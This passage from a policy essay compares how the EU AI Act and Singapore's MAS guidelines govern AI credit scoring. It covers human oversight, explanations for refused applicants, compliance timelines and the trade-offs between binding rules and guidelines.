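Oversight is also expensive when loans are small. Juneja and Sane remark that someone who approves a thousand recommendations a day isn't overseeing the model. Over an eight-hour day, that reviewer would have about 29 seconds for each. They suggest that banks measure how often the human decision differs from the model's recommendation. A low rate is a useful warning sign, though it may only mean that the model is good. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, say that a bank's governance framework might need to specify the purpose of human intervention. Mohanty doesn't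 specify its purpose. In the SMBC Group interview he looked forward to AI agents that make decisions without continuous input from users, but he has not explained how his call for human oversight would apply to them.

An appeal is also of little use to someone who doesn't know what to contest or change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. They had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualified them. A language model's explanation was that their assets were too high, which was true. But if they had brought their assets under the limit and applied again, they would still have been rejected because of the home.

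The study tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules for welfare benefits and computer access. Where more than one reason might apply, 37% of the explanations that gave a complete and true reason cited facts that the person could not have reversed the refusal by changing. The best models gave people something they could usefully change in 92% to 99% of cases. The study didn't cover credit models, which usually add up a score instead of applying separate rules. But a low score can also have several causes, and fixing one may not be enough.

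Lenders could deal with part of this by re-running the model with altered inputs until the answer changed, then telling the applicant which changes made the difference. They wouldn't need to understand the model's inner workings. Despite their doubts about explanation, Juneja and Sane want every refusal to come with this information. But if the bank updates its model often, the information may be out of date before she reapplies.

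Explaining decisions based on behavioural data can make the data less useful. An applicant who learns that irregular phone top-ups counted against her can start topping up every Monday without becoming any more likely to repay. If enough people do this, the data will stop predicting repayment, so the lender has a reason to keep its explanations vague. Mohanty wants lenders to rely on this kind of data and to give people a clear way to appeal, but he hasn't said what a lender should do when the two conflict.

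## How his position compares with the EU AI Act and Singapore's 2026 guidelines

The European Union has written some of what Mohanty asks for into law. Under its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, banks will have to check new credit-scoring models for bias, have people oversee them, and explain decisions to affected customers. Mohanty has mentioned the Act in public at least twice, in a sentence or so each time, without attacking it.

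### His remarks on the Act

In the SMBC Group interview, he said that countries regulate AI differently, citing the Act's "risk-based approach" and the sector-specific guidance of the United States. He said "context-sensitive policies" should be the priority. He seems to prefer Singapore's approach, but he doesn't say what is wrong with the other two.

In his Istanbul keynote a few months later, Mohanty praised the Act and Veritas, saying that such efforts "ensure AI systems are explainable, auditable, and free from harmful bias". This gave both too much credit, because the Act's duties on credit scoring didn't apply yet, and a bank could complete a Veritas assessment and still have a biased model.

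His labels don't distinguish Singapore very well either. MAS's guidance is sector-specific because MAS regulates only finance. Fintech News Singapore reported that when MAS proposed new AI guidelines in November 2025, its deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, called them "risk-based". The Act also takes context into account in one respect, because a bank's duties depend on what it uses a model for. The sharp contrast between a flexible Singapore and a rule-bound Europe comes largely from other people.

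### Which financial uses the Act covers

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, most of which are listed in its Annex III. The two financial uses are judging individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

The list does not include car insurance, home insurance or lending to companies. The Act would therefore cover small-business lending, which Mohanty favours, when the borrower is a sole trader, but probably not when it is the trader's company. The entry on credit also makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud, so a system that flags a stolen identity can hold up a loan without counting as high-risk.

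The Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or have it developed under their own name, and deployers, which use it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both a provider and a deployer.

The EU AI Act makes some allowances for banks because they already have supervisors. A bank that follows EU financial law on internal governance meets most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system and fulfils its duty as a deployer to monitor the model. It can keep the Act's paperwork with its other regulatory records. The national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act against the bank. According to the law firm Cooley, this is still the case after the EU's 2026 amendments, which gave the European Commission's AI Office more power over some other systems.

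Those amendments also delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III uses, including credit and insurance, to 2 December 2027.

Models already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank could launch a scoring model in November 2027, leave its design alone, and use it for years without meeting the new duties. Most banks eventually rebuild their models as borrowers' behaviour changes, so the exemption should matter less over time. Until then it favours old models, even though they may be no fairer than new ones.

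### What MAS did in 2024 to 2026

MAS's move towards firmer supervision began while Mohanty was still there. In 2024 it reviewed how major banks were using AI, and that December it published a paper describing good practices it had found, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and rating how much each use mattered.

MAS then drafted guidelines that built on the review. It opened a consultation on them on 13 November 2025 (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025), six days before the Commission proposed its delay. Mohanty had already left MAS, and his main statements on AI governance predate the draft.

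MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and every kind of AI, including the fraud detection, company lending and car insurance uses that the Act's high-risk list leaves out. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations: firms should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of AI from outside suppliers, and do all this in proportion to the risk.

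Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes how the November 2025 draft would work. A firm would list its uses of AI and rate each one on the harm a failure could do, the complexity of the system, and how far the firm relies on it without human checks. The rating would determine how much testing, explanation and human oversight the system needed. The firm would also document its development work well enough for an independent reviewer to understand it and potentially reproduce the results.

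Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the Singapore guidelines from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the 2027 stage covers oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 stage covers controls throughout a system's life and the firm's capabilities. Tan also reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 about further guidance on AI agents.

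Singapore's guidelines aren't law. Under MAS's general policy, breaching its guidelines is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but a firm's record of following them can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk. Hogan Lovells expected MAS to check AI governance in routine inspections, which would give banks a strong reason to comply.

### One credit model under both regimes

Suppose a bank builds a model to score people for unsecured loans and introduces it in Singapore and an EU country in November 2028, when all these dates have passed. The Singapore column below draws on Hogan Lovells' account of the draft and on MAS's 2018 FEAT principles. The guidelines are meant to complement those principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*.

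| | In the EU country | In Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Reduce foreseeable risks, examine the data for bias, test accuracy, write technical documents, assess the effect on people's fundamental rights | List the model, rate its risk, and test and document it to match |
| Who approves it | The bank, which declares that the model complies and registers it in an EU database | The bank, under rules its board and senior management oversee |
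| Who checks later | The national financial supervisor | MAS |
| In use | Keep logs, have trained staff oversee the model, tell applicants about it | Monitor the model, have capable staff oversee it, tell applicants about it |
| Numerical limit on unfairness | None | None |
| If an applicant is refused | She has a legal right to an explanation | She should get an explanation and a review if she asks, but has no legal right to them under FEAT |
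| If the bank falls short | Orders to correct or withdraw the model, and fines | Pressure from MAS, and possibly a worse risk assessment |

The technical work is much the same in both places. The bank checks its own model before launch, because the Act doesn't require an outside auditor for credit scoring. The Act requires the bank to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against it, but it doesn't name a metric, so it wouldn't settle which of the gaps in the earlier lending example was unfair. European standards bodies are writing the technical detail, and industry experts sit on their committees, so the objection that firms help to write their own standards applies to Europe as well.

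The difference is greater for the refused applicant. If the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 of the Act entitles her to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. She can also complain to the supervisor. The Act doesn't give her a right to appeal, but EU data protection law gives her the right to contest a significant decision made by a machine alone and to have a person intervene. A bank in Singapore that followed FEAT might treat her just as well. If it didn't, she could complain to MAS.

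Her right to an explanation under the EU AI Act has weaknesses too. Refusing an explanation isn't among the breaches for which the Act sets maximum fines, so the penalty depends on national law. It is also unclear whether she could use the right today. The European Union postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties, but not the later chapter that contains the right to an explanation. Yet the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies them won't apply until December 2027. Even then, she may not have the right if the model predates that deadline and its design hasn't changed.

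The maximum fine for breaching most provider and deployer duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €20 billion could in theory pay €600 million. For small firms the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up lender with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000.

MAS can't fine a bank for breaching guidelines, but it can make non-compliance expensive in other ways. In 2023, after DBS's digital banking services repeatedly failed, it raised the bank's additional capital requirement to about S$1.6 billion. That case concerned outages, and MAS hasn't yet shown how it would respond to an unfair model, since the AI guidelines don't take effect until 2027.

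### Continuity or a change of mind

MAS presents the guidelines as a continuation of its principles-based approach, and told the press that respondents to the consultation had expressed "strong support" for that approach. Firms can still adapt their methods to the nature and scale of their AI use. Some of the content also carries over from earlier guidance. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) highlights a point that was already in FEAT, that a firm answers for AI it gets from someone else. MAS also continues to work with industry, and in July 2026 it formed a taskforce with the Association of Banks in Singapore to strengthen defences against the cyber and technology risks of the most advanced models.

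The support MAS received is weak evidence that the approach works, because firms have an obvious reason to prefer guidelines they can adapt to themselves. One respondent, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), represents firms the guidelines will cover. It strongly supported MAS's aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and financial stability.

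Other commentators see a departure from MAS's earlier approach. According to a Fintech News Singapore article, MAS decided it needed a more structured approach than FEAT and Veritas because newer AI develops faster and is more deeply embedded in firms' operations. Hogan Lovells describes a shift from principles-based guidance to "supervisory-ready expectations".

Few firms are known to have tried Veritas during the voluntary period, which gives this reading some support. If most firms had been checking their AI thoroughly on their own, MAS would have had less reason to set deadlines for doing so. But the technology had also changed. MAS wrote FEAT for models that help make decisions about customers, and by 2025 banks were also using generative AI to write code and summarise documents. MAS might have wanted something broader even if it was fully satisfied with FEAT.

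Both readings are partly right. The guidelines are still principles in that firms choose how to meet them, but they are much less voluntary than FEAT was. This flexibility fits Mohanty's preference for context-sensitive policies, but the guidelines fit less well with the trust he expressed in financial institutions to use AI responsibly, since MAS now intends to check that they do.

### The case for binding rules

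The best argument for binding rules is that they give customers a legal right they can rely on when a bank doesn't want to cooperate, whatever the supervisor's priorities are. A bank usually has little to lose by ignoring someone it has just refused a small loan. MAS might notice if the bank ignored thousands of people, but supervisors look for patterns and have little time for individual cases.

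Binding rules can also protect careful firms from careless competitors. A lender that tests its model for bias and gives up some profitable loans because of what it finds is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't test. The low take-up of Veritas is consistent with this, though firms may have found the method difficult. The new guidelines should reduce the problem because they apply to every financial institution. But supervisors usually deal with firms in private, so a bank can't easily tell whether MAS is as strict with its rivals.

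The Act treats similar cases less equally than it might seem to. Its exemption treats two identical models differently if one went into use a day before the deadline and the other after it. Two banks could also defend opposite choices of fairness metric until a standard or a court settled the matter.

### The case against them

The best evidence against binding rules comes from the EU. It admits in the preamble to the amending law that late technical standards and late national arrangements had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Firms faced a legal deadline without an agreed way to show that they had complied. The EU also warns that keeping the August 2026 date could have raised costs significantly, though it gives no figure.

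Singapore did this in the opposite order. The MindForge handbook came out more than six months before the final guidelines, and the first expectations apply a year after the guidelines. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the approach Mohanty promotes, because firms have a method before they have to meet the expectations.

Cost matters particularly for the tiny loans he wants banks to make. Suppose compliance costs any lender €100,000 a year. A bank making 500,000 loans would spend 20 cents on each. A start-up making 5,000 loans of €200 would spend €20 on each, a tenth of the amount lent, and might decide to serve richer customers instead. The EU has tried to limit this effect by letting small firms meet parts of the quality management requirement more simply. MAS relies on proportionality to do this, which is more flexible but leaves a small lender less sure what will satisfy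 its supervisor.

The evidence on rigidity is more mixed. The EU had to pass another law to change a date, but it did so in about eight months, while MAS took almost eleven to finalize its draft guidelines. The two aren't fully comparable, because the EU was making only limited changes and had a deadline to meet. Even so, a legislature can evidently move quickly when it has to. Guidelines still have an advantage where good practice isn't yet known, as with AI agents, because MAS can revise its expectations without a vote.

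These arguments apply to different parts of the problem. Europe's difficulties arose mainly over technical requirements for high-risk systems, where firms needed standards that didn't exist. A bank doesn't need an agreed fairness metric to give refused applicants its reasons and have a person reconsider their cases. MAS has recommended both since 2018, and Singapore could make them binding while leaving the choice of tests to guidelines. Customers of banks that don't follow FEAT need these protections, and banks that already follow it would face only modest costs.
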